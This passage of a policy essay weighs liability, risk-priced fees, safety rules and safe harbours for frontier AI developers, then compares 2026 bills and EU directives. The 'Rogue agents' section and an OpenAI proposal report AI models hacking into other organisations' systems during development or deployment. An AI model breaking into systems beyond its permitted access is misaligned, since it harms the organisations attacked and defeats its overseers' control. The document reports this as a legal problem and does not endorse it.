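| 0.2% | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | Higher |
| 2% | 20% | 15% | 0.75 | Lower |

The method encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert whose research points to 0.2% will expect others to have seen similar evidence, and so will expect that answer to be more common than the group predicts. Answering honestly then gives the expert the best chance of a bonus, as long as they believe most others are also answering honestly.

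Collusion can defeat this. A group of experts could agree to answer 0.02% and to predict that hardly anyone else will. Their answer would then be more common than predicted, so they would earn a bonus for a false estimate. Trout would fine colluders, reward whistleblowers and make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers. He would also ban participants from polling experts just before the survey, because if they already knew how others would answer, no answer would be more common than they predicted.

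Developers have a reason to lie, because an estimate of 0.1% instead of 0.2% would save this developer $950 million. Trout's best remedy is to ignore a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Each developer's answers would then affect only its rivals' fees, and it would gain from raising those. But a handful of companies that answer the same survey every year might learn to keep each other's fees low. Many independent experts also hope to work for these companies or rely on them for access to their models.

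Even honest experts can be wrong, and the method would reward a mistake that most of them shared because it compares their answers only with each other. The experts may also disagree enough to make the fee look arbitrary. In the example, a 0.02% risk means a fee of $190 million and a 2% risk means $19 billion.

The survey question also has to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Trout's sample question is about the risk from any AI system trained with a given amount of computing power, so a fee based on the answer would be the same for both. To reward care, the experts would have to judge each developer separately, which means knowing what precautions it takes.

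### Harms beyond any payment

Governments can run out of money too. The United States could borrow $950 billion, but a pandemic several times as costly as Covid-19 might exceed anything it could raise. A disaster could also destroy the courts, banks or records needed to pay victims, or kill everyone. Trout acknowledges in a footnote that governments, like companies, are judgment-proof against such risks. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible.

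The aim of compensating victims offers no guidance when a disaster would leave no one to pay or no way to pay them. Schemes that collect money after the disaster can't deter anyone either, because neither a developer nor the rivals who would share its bill have reason to fear a bill that nobody will be left to send. Catastrophe bonds would also fail, because an investor who would die in the disaster loses nothing more by forfeiting the bond, and so would charge nothing extra to cover extinction. The developer's owners have a reason to be careful because they would die too, but that doesn't make them take the other eight billion lives into account.

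Only payments made before a catastrophe, such as Trout's fee and the damages Weil proposes for near misses, can make developers take account of these risks. The government could share the fee among the people at risk. An $80 billion fee for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would come to $10 per person. That would pay people for bearing the risk, but the developer's incentive would be the same whoever received the money.

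A developer with $50 billion couldn't pay an $80 billion fee, or the fee for any model with more than about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of causing extinction. Many experts think the danger from AI as a whole is far greater. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 experts, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5%. If experts attributed even a tiny part of that risk to one model, the fee would amount to a ban on training it.

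## When should safety rules do the work instead of liability?

Governments usually deal with serious dangers through safety rules rather than fees or lawsuits. In the running example, a regulator could order the developer to take the $300 million precaution that halves its risk of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The developer then needs enough money to pay for the precaution, and for a fine if it disobeys, but not for the damage a disaster would cause.

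A developer with $50 billion that skips the precaution saves $300 million and adds only $50 million to its expected damages, so it gains $250 million. If inspectors would catch it half the time, a fine of more than $500 million would remove that gain, and the developer could easily pay it. Small fines would not work. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that California's 2025 law on frontier AI limits fines to $1 million.

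### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four factors for choosing between liability and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

For frontier AI, the strongest reason to prefer safety rules is that developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. If a developer with $50 billion could cause $1 trillion in harm, liability gives it only a twentieth of the incentive it should have to prevent that harm. A regulator can require it to take full precautions.

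The chance that a developer will escape being sued also favours rules, though less strongly. If investigators had only an even chance of tracing the disaster to the developer, the precaution would save the developer $25 million in expected liability instead of $50 million. A regulator can act before any harm occurs. But this advantage matters less for catastrophes than for small harms, because investigators would try much harder to trace a catastrophe to its source.

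Liability is usually cheaper to run than safety rules, because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas inspectors must visit safe companies as well as dangerous ones. The difference matters less for frontier AI, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models. An agency that cost $100 million a year would be worth the money if it cut a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion disaster to 0.19%. Its rules would also impose costs on developers, which could be much larger than its budget.

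The best argument for liability is that developers understand their models better than any agency does. Suppose one model has a 0.2% chance of causing the disaster and another has a 0.02% chance, and the $300 million precaution would halve either risk. It prevents $1 billion of expected harm from the riskier model but only $100 million from the safer one. A regulator who can't tell the models apart must order the precaution for both or neither. Ordering it for both wastes $200 million on the safer model, though that is better than ordering it for neither. Strict liability would lead each developer to the right decision if both could pay for the disaster.

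A developer with $50 billion may know exactly which precaution its model needs and still not buy it, because it can't lose more than $50 billion however large the harm. Developers' knowledge is therefore a strong argument for liability when they could pay the damages, but a weak one for catastrophes, unless insurance or near-miss damages put more of their money at stake.

Shavell concludes that liability should be the main way to control ordinary torts, but that regulators should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. The possible harm from frontier AI is large enough to place it among those activities, though it fits less well because regulators may not know what to require.

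### The exchange in Lawfare

Two 2024 articles in Lawfare disagreed about how large a role liability should have. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give tort law "an important, albeit subsidiary, role". They would probably choose regulation if they could have only one, but they want tort law to fill the gap until good rules exist and to supplement those rules afterwards. Weil would rely mainly on liability and use rules where it falls short.

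Neither liability nor regulation is fast. Courts can judge a new practice without waiting for an agency to update its rules, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that a claim may take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. Most cases also settle, so judges get few chances to develop the law. Weil answers that a statute could announce strict liability and punitive damages in advance, and that developers would respond to expected liability long before a court awarded damages. This is a good answer to the worry about slow courts, but one attraction of tort law is that it already applies while Congress argues about regulation, and Weil's statute would also have to pass a legislature.

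Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that judges and juries have the expertise to tell whether a developer took reasonable care, and warn that many of the experts who could advise them have close ties to the industry. But they think companies would find it harder to influence courts in 50 states than a single agency. Weil replies that regulators would face the same technical questions as juries, and would have to answer them earlier and with less evidence.

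Weil argues that rules hold back more useful innovation than liability does for the same reduction in risk, because an agency will inevitably make some rules too strict and others too lax. He adds that labs would probably take the clearly worthwhile precautions even without rules if they expected to pay for the harm they cause. But they don't expect to pay for the largest harms, which is why the developer with $50 billion skips the $300 million precaution.

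The most important disagreement is about very large harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that bankruptcy limits what a company pays, and judges sometimes refuse to impose "enormous" liability even when a company could pay more. They see safety rules as the obvious remedy. Weil agrees that existing tort law falls short but would fix it with near-miss damages and compulsory insurance. His case for putting liability at the centre depends on those reforms, and without them van der Merwe and colleagues have the better argument about catastrophes.

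### What the two sides have said since

Weil (2025) adds in *The Case for AI Liability* that liability can work even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Legislators must agree on the risk before they can decide how strict a rule should be, but a sceptic and a pessimist can both accept that a company should pay for whatever harm it does. He also thinks that advance approval, like that required for new medicines, gives companies little reason to keep improving safety once they have it.

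The point about disagreement holds for harms that a court can measure after they happen, but not for uninsurable risks. A jury setting damages for a near miss would have to estimate the same probability that the legislators disagree about.

Ramakrishnan has changed his mind more than once. A few months after the Lawfare article, he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature and that the United States should build on tort law instead. By 2026 he thought highly dangerous capabilities were emerging, and he now calls for rules that force developers to investigate and reduce their risks and give independent parties the power to check that they do.

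Ramakrishnan's main reason is that liability discourages developers from looking for danger. A company that tests its model and finds a problem creates evidence for future plaintiffs, and perhaps grounds for punitive damages. This happens in other industries too, but he considers it worse in AI because society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. He calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

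He also warns that a developer facing a ruinous lawsuit might gamble on something even riskier to save itself. Suppose the developer with $50 billion has a 90% chance of losing everything in a pending case. It then effectively has only $5 billion left to lose, so halving the risk of a new disaster saves it $5 million instead of $50 million.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, and disputes Weil's claim that courts in negligence cases rarely examine the decision to release a dangerous model. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In a British case from 1951, a judge said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan expects juries to treat AI the same way, and found no case in which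 a developer had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. If he is right, negligence liability can discourage dangerous releases more than the standard economic model suggests, at least when the developer can pay damages.

### Why using both can be better than using either

Regulators understand some of the dangers a developer faces, but only the developer's own engineers understand others. The developer can pay for some of the resulting harms but not others. The table shows what the developer with $50 billion would do about three precautions, each of which benefits society more than it costs. It assumes strict liability and a regulator that enforces its rules.

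| Precaution | Rules alone | Liability alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the regulator: $300 million to halve a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster | Takes it | Skips it | Takes it |
| Known only to the developer: $20 million to remove a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident | Skips it | Takes it | Takes it |
| Known only to the developer: another $300 million to halve the chance of the $1 trillion disaster again | Skips it | Skips it | Skips it |

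Using both safety rules and liability secures two of the three precautions. The third is the hardest to secure, because the regulator doesn't know to require it and the developer doesn't stand to lose enough to take it voluntarily. Near-miss damages and risk-priced fees are meant to secure such precautions.

Rules can also make negligence liability work better. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, show that negligence alone can lead to the wrong amount of care when companies are unsure what a court will require, and that regulation can correct this. In the running example, a developer needs $150 billion in assets before it will take the precaution, and such doubt can raise that threshold to $300 billion. A published rule requiring the precaution would remove the doubt if courts treated breaking the rule as proof of negligence. A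 company with Anthropic's estimated $236 billion would then take a precaution that the doubt would have led it to skip, even without inspections.

American courts already rely partly on safety rules to decide liability. They often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and they give considerable weight to industry standards. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that even voluntary frameworks, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risk, may therefore carry legal weight. Courts judge companies by what is reasonable, which may be stricter than what most companies do.

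Legislators could also use liability to enforce duties to investigate. Ramakrishnan suggests, for example, that a developer should owe extra damages if it harms someone and had not hired credible independent experts to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers might have to pay personally. This would make ignorance more expensive, though he doubts that such measures could fully offset a developer's reasons for not looking.

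### What a safe harbour buys

Following the rules doesn't normally protect a company from being sued. Courts treat it as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still decide that the company should have done more. A compliance defence reduces or removes liability for companies that follow a particular rule. If it removes liability completely, it is called a safe harbour.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies certify AI developers that choose to take part. The government would authorise and oversee these bodies. In return, participating developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models.

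A safe harbour can persuade a developer to take a precaution that liability alone would not. Suppose a developer has $50 billion, and certification costs $80 million and requires a measure that halves the 0.2% risk of disaster. Under strict liability, the measure saves the developer only $50 million in expected damages, so it declines. If certification also ends its liability, the developer avoids a 0.2% chance of losing everything, which is worth $100 million, so it gets certified. Society avoids $1 billion of expected harm, but if the disaster happens anyway, the victims have no claim on the developer's $50 billion.

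The developer would accept the same bargain if certification required $80 million of paperwork that made nobody safer, and victims would then have given up their claims for nothing. A developer with $400 billion would have taken the useful measure without a safe harbour, so protecting it costs victims up to $400 billion and adds no safety. In every case, the certified developer no longer faces liability for the harms the safe harbour covers, so it has less reason to look for precautions that the certifiers have not thought of. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this could make safety practices rigid while the understanding of AI safety is still immature.

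There are also reasonable arguments for letting compliance with safety rules limit liability. Fear of a mistaken verdict can drive a company out of an activity that is worth more to society than it earns for the company, as AI may be. For such activities, the economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer would sometimes let compliance with a safety standard rule out liability, and in other cases only reduce the penalty. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, suggests that immunity could also encourage companies to be open about their practices. This would help with the problem that worries Ramakrishnan, since a developer with immunity has less to fear from its own test results.

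Merely reducing the penalty would not work for a catastrophe unless the award fell below what the developer could pay. If compliance halved a $1 trillion award, the developer with $50 billion would still go bankrupt, so it would have no financial reason to comply. Schwartzstein and Shleifer also find that the best arrangement depends on how competent regulators and courts are. For AI, this is a reason to start with narrow safe harbours for dangers against which regulators already know an effective precaution, and to leave liability in place for the rest.

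### Harms that lawsuits can't reach

Some AI harms would leave victims unpaid and developers undeterred under almost any liability rule. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) notes that a strict regime might drive developers abroad, and that a court may struggle to collect from a company with few assets in the country where the harm occurred. A foreign lab might have $50 billion at home but only $1 billion within reach of American courts. Halving a 0.2% risk of catastrophe would then save it $1 million in expected liability. Treaties could oblige countries to enforce each other's judgments, but Weil admits that one between the United States and China may not be feasible. Domestic safety rules have a similar weakness, because a regulator can bar a foreign company from selling its model, but a ban does little about a model that anyone can download.

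Governments are often immune from lawsuits, so victims might be unable to sue if a state took over its leading AI labs. The state could waive its immunity so that victims would get paid, but Weil doubts that this would make officials much more careful, because they care more about political consequences than about damages paid from the public budget. Regulation may not help much either when the government that writes the rules also runs the lab.

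Courts also don't compensate some kinds of loss. Ramakrishnan describes an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing negligence law, the customer would probably recover nothing from the developer, since companies rarely have a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. He thinks courts should extend the duty to cover AI behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. Extending tort law to election interference would be much harder, because no particular person has a measurable injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues think rules are more promising there, because a regulator can require precautions without identifying a victim.

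Proving causation is another obstacle. In a negligence case, even a victim who knows that AI was involved must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, the victim must show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it. Strict liability removes the need to show this, but the victim must still link the harm to a particular model.

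Courts can relax these requirements. When victims of DES, a drug given to pregnant women, could not tell which company had made the pills, some American courts let them recover from manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. Ramakrishnan expects similar flexibility for AI, especially where the developer was clearly negligent. But he also points out that requiring proof of causation may reduce a developer's liability when it releases a model in a more dangerous way. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can keep records of what each user did. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, there may be no such records, so victims will find it harder to show which model an attacker used.

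### If liability only has to pay victims

A legislature that cared only about compensation could avoid many of these problems with a no-fault fund that paid victims without requiring proof of which model had hurt them. But unless developers paid into the fund according to their risk, regulators would have to do almost all the work of preventing harm.

This division of labour would suit much current AI policy. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) observes that work on responsible AI has concentrated on preventing harm through tools such as impact assessments, safeguards and audits, and gives the European Union's AI Act as an example. If those tools work well, separating compensation from prevention might do little harm. But of the three precautions in the table, rules alone secure only the one the regulator already knows about. The developer would no longer have a financial reason to spend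 $20 million to prevent a $10 billion accident, even though it could have paid for the damage in full.

If a legislature replaced lawsuits with a fund that pays victims regardless of fault, regulators would also lose a source of information. Plaintiffs who have to prove negligence search through a company's records, and Ramakrishnan cites research finding that private lawsuits have helped bring about car recalls. In a suit over a teenager's suicide, the complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. The company says it tested the model thoroughly. A court can make both sides produce evidence on that question, but a no-fault fund can pay victims without it. The legislature would therefore have to give regulators the power to demand company records and enough expert staff to understand them.

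## Which aim do current AI liability laws and bills serve?

An Illinois bill would protect frontier developers from most lawsuits over catastrophes, while a campaign group's model bill would make them pay even if they had been careful. A bipartisan Senate bill and the European Union's new Product Liability Directive fall between those positions. All four affect who can win a lawsuit, but none requires developers to carry insurance or sets up a fund for victims, so a developer with $50 billion that caused $1 trillion of harm would still be unable to pay for most of it.

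### State laws that rely on disclosure

On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the third American state law on frontier AI after those of California and New York. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws together as essentially a national framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers of the most advanced systems to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it is the first state law to require independent safety audits.

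These duties are meant to prevent harm rather than to compensate victims. Ann O'Leary writes in the Daily Herald that the fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is 1% of the $300 million precaution in the running example, so the audits probably matter more than the fines. Victims must still rely on ordinary tort law, although a developer's failure to follow its own published safety plan would be useful evidence of negligence.

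### The Illinois bill to shield developers

A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol and a transparency report, agree to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or sign a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing.

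Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and at least $1 billion in property damage. Munis (2026) notes in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the protection would cover cases in which AI helped someone make or use a biological or nuclear weapon.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion carelessly causes a $40 billion disaster. Under ordinary negligence law, it would be liable to its victims and could afford to pay them in full. Under SB 3444, it would owe them nothing as long as it had published its documents and had not been reckless. The Price-Anderson Act also limits what nuclear companies owe, but in exchange it guarantees victims about $16.3 billion. SB 3444 provides no fund or insurance for victims.

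The bill also gives developers a financial reason to let damage grow past its threshold. A careless developer whose model does $900 million of property damage may owe all of it under ordinary law, but owes nothing if the damage reaches $1.1 billion. A shutdown system that stopped the accident at $900 million could therefore cost the developer $900 million in damages.

Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious danger. A developer might well be reckless if it discovered a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster and refused to spend $300 million to halve that chance, but one that never ran the tests might only be careless, and the bill would protect it. This would worsen the problem Ramakrishnan describes, that liability discourages companies from looking for danger.

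Anat Lior told Munis that the law typically ignores state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers almost complete protection in return for meeting a weak requirement. Munis adds that the bill provides no way to enforce the safety plans. SB 315 will soon require large developers to publish their safety practices, so SB 3444 would reward them for roughly what they will have to do anyway.

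Anthropic also opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports that Scott Wisor, of the campaign group Secure AI Project, said 90% of people the group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll is weak evidence about this bill because the question, as Wisor described it, was about exempting companies in general rather than those that met certain conditions.

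The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as still in committee.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444 in April 2026, and the bill's sponsor called it a company initiative. A spokesperson argued that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI also wanted states to pass similar rules that could become a national standard.

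A month later the company disowned the bill's main provision. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony to the Illinois Senate in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbour for an endorsement. This is not very convincing, because protection from liability was the main thing developers stood to gain from the bill. The change still mattered in practice, since OpenAI supported SB 315 instead.

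OpenAI's later statements favour safety rules over liability. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) calls for federal testing to prevent harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) goes further and calls for mandatory national safety requirements, but does not mention liability. OpenAI has therefore dropped its support for a shield without proposing who should pay after a disaster.

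One of its proposals would nevertheless help victims, who can't sue if they don't know who hacked them. If a developer's model broke through another organisation's security during development or testing and then accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing.

### Strict liability without insurance

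In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act (Tsalidis, 2026). It would declare the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The thresholds are 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries can add up over twelve months, so the Act could cover both a single disaster and a chatbot that harmed many people separately.

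These thresholds are similar to those in SB 3444, but the effect is the opposite. The table shows what victims of a $10 billion disaster could recover from a developer with $50 billion:

| The developer was | Ordinary negligence law | SB 3444 | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Nothing | Nothing | $10 billion |
| Careless | $10 billion | Nothing | $10 billion |
| Reckless | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |

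For a disaster of this size, the ARCH Act serves both aims. Victims receive full compensation, and the developer has reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost. But for a $1 trillion disaster, each $10 billion entry in the table becomes $50 billion, and victims receive nothing for the other 95% of their losses. Halving a 0.2% risk of that disaster reduces the developer's expected liability by only $50 million.

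The Act contains no compulsory insurance, fund or public backstop to close this gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that a single failure could do more harm than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". If so, the developer probably couldn't absorb it either, and the Act would entitle victims to compensation they couldn't fully collect. The Act also creates no punitive damages that could make developers pay for near misses.

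Joint and several liability helps a little. Suppose a developer with $236 billion trains a model, and another frontier developer with $50 billion retrains it and causes the disaster. Victims could claim against both and collect $286 billion. But halving the risk would save the larger company only $236 million, so it still wouldn't spend $300 million to do so.

The Act makes it harder to avoid liability by using a subsidiary. It counts a parent company as a developer if the parent has day-to-day managerial authority over how the subsidiary builds or releases models. The Act exempts passive investors and any separate company that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations, even if that company removes a frontier model's safeguards and sells the result. Ordinary tort law would still apply to that company, while the Act would hold the original developer liable. A developer that publishes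 a model for anyone to download would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes.

State attorneys general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if critical infrastructure was involved. Five million dollars is trivial for these companies. An unlimited penalty would be more serious, but after a disaster that bankrupted the developer, the state might compete with victims for the same money. The Act also does not define "violation", and its central provision requires payment for harm rather than any particular precaution, so it is unclear whether a penalty could punish carelessness that had not yet caused a catastrophe.

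For smaller harms, a companion bill would apply product liability to frontier models. The developer would count as the model's manufacturer unless someone else had substantially and unforeseeably altered it (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Victims would have to show that the model was defective, which the ARCH Act does not require.

### Making the deployer pay

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, in September 2025. Hawley compared harmful AI to a defective toy car, where parents can sue the maker if the car injures their child (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Drug & Device Law (2025) lists four grounds for a claim under the bill: careless design, careless failure to warn, breach of an express promise about the product, and strict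 liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect.

The bill's most unusual provision applies when the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* then lets victims hold the deployer (the business or person using the system) liable instead. The deployer can try to recover the money from the developer.

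Suppose a bank uses an AI agent from a start-up that has $100 million, and a defect in the agent costs the bank's customers $2 billion. The start-up goes bankrupt, so the bank pays the customers $2 billion and recovers at most $100 million. The customers are compensated, but the bank may have done nothing wrong. The rule might also improve safety, because a bank facing that risk would prefer a developer that could pay its debts and might require it to carry insurance. If the start-up could have paid, the court would have to dismiss the claims against the bank, as long as the bank had neither misused the agent nor substantially modified it.

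This works only if the deployer has enough money. No bank could pay for a $1 trillion disaster. Terrorists who use a model to make a weapon have few assets, so there may be nobody to pay in place of a bankrupt developer.

Another provision would apply the Act to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. A law can't make developers more careful in the past, so this provision serves only compensation. Other parts serve both aims. The bill would cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, and it would require foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive legal papers.

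### Rogue agents

In September 2026 Hawley turned to AI agents that break into computer systems, after several companies disclosed that their models had done so. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he planned a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Hawley announced the bill with Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that they had introduced it.

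The Senate panel's proposal is mainly meant to deter harm. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators argued that civil and criminal liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks. Criminal penalties can deter managers even when damages can't, but they don't compensate victims, such as a hospital whose systems have crashed.

It matters a great deal whether the final text of Hawley's bill requires recklessness. SB 3444 would also leave reckless developers liable, and its critics think that standard is far too low. Hawley's bill would be better for victims than SB 3444 if it added a claim for recklessness without removing their existing negligence claims. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, describes the Hawley bill's standard differently, as a failure to put reasonable limits on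 a model's hacking skills. That is closer to negligence, and would cover a developer that should have noticed a danger but didn't.

A discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released on 7 October 2026, would go further, as Targeted News Service reported. Stanciuc writes that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. That could help the hacked hospital, which may never have dealt with the company whose agent attacked it. At a hearing a week before the draft's release, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had urged senators to adopt strict liability for developers.

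Strict liability suits hacking by AI agents better than it suits many other AI harms. A large developer can usually pay for the damage from a single attack on a company or a hospital, so a developer that expects to pay has good reason to prevent one. Without an insurance requirement, though, strict liability would do much less to compensate the victims of an attack that shut down hospitals across the country.

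Senate leaders have also been negotiating a broader law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The negotiators, who include the Senate majority leader John Thune, had not published a text by mid-September. The bill would also override state AI laws, and its effect on victims will depend partly on whether it also overrides their right to sue under state tort law.

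The Trump America AI Act, a separate proposal that was a discussion draft in March 2026, would create a duty for developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Unlike the senators' negotiations, it expressly allows states to give people greater protection.

### The Trump administration's preference for existing law

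The Trump administration supports liability but sees less need for new legislation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". Eastland reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

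Bessent's argument is about deterrence, and the standard economic model supports it for harms that companies can afford. But the model assumes that companies expect to be held liable. Eastland finds few precedents on who is responsible for a rogue agent or how careful its developer must be. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an agent acting on its own. Weil warns that under current law, nobody might be liable if an agent did something that would be a crime for a person.

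This uncertainty can weaken deterrence even when the developer has plenty of money. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million to remove a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident. If it were sure to be held liable, the precaution would save it $100 million in expected damages. If it thought it had only a one-in-ten chance of being held liable, the precaution would save it only $10 million, so it would skip it. If that estimate were right, victims of an accident would have only a one-in-ten chance of winning compensation.

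On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. The warning could help victims if companies obey it, but the task force did not specify the consequences of disobeying. Existing law also does not solve the $1 trillion problem.

### The European Union's two directives

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) imposes strict liability for defective products, including software and AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. A model released in November 2026 would therefore come under the old rules unless its developer later modified it substantially.

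The new directive is mainly about compensation. A victim must still prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that it is likely. Companies that share responsibility are jointly and severally liable. A company still owes the full amount if someone else, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm.

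The new directive also stops countries from capping a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The 1985 directive allowed such a cap as long as it was at least €70 million, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. A cap would have been especially restrictive for AI, because every copy of a model may share the same defect. If one defect had killed 1,000 people, a €70 million cap would have left €70,000 for each death.

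Removing the cap serves both aims, but other limits remain. Only individuals can claim, and they can't recover for property they use exclusively for work. If a defective AI system shut down a power grid, an injured patient could claim but a factory that lost a week's production could not. These limits might exclude a large part of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster.

A company can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Countries may remove this defence in some cases. The defence is a serious weakness for frontier AI, where the most worrying failures may be ones that nobody can yet detect. Victims of such a failure would receive nothing, and developers would have less reason to do the research that might reveal it.

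The directive does not require insurance. If the liable company is insolvent, countries may use existing compensation schemes for the victims or create new ones, preferably without public money, but they don't have to.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have filled some of the gaps. It would have helped both individuals and businesses bring claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Future of Life Institute went further and called for strict liability for general-purpose AI systems in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023).

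The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal would have made it easier to win a lawsuit but would not have guaranteed that the defendant could pay. It included a later review of whether some AI operators should face strict liability and whether they needed insurance. The withdrawal canceled that review too, and each country's own law still governs claims outside the Product Liability Directive.

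### How the laws and bills compare

The table shows each measure's status in early December 2026, or the latest reported stage for pending bills. "Both, within limits" means a measure can compensate victims and encourage care, but only up to what the liable companies can pay.

| Law or proposal | Status | Standard | Who is liable | Cap or shield | Insurance, fund or backstop | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
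| California, New York and Illinois safety laws | Enacted; Illinois's takes effect in January 2027 | Disclosure and reporting, plus audits in Illinois | Developers, for fines | Fines of up to $3 million in Illinois | None | Deterrence |
| Illinois SB 3444 | In committee | Intent or recklessness | Developer | Full shield for other developers that publish safety documents | None | Neither |
| ARCH Act | Model bill | Strict liability | All frontier developers involved | No cap on damages | None | Both, within limits |
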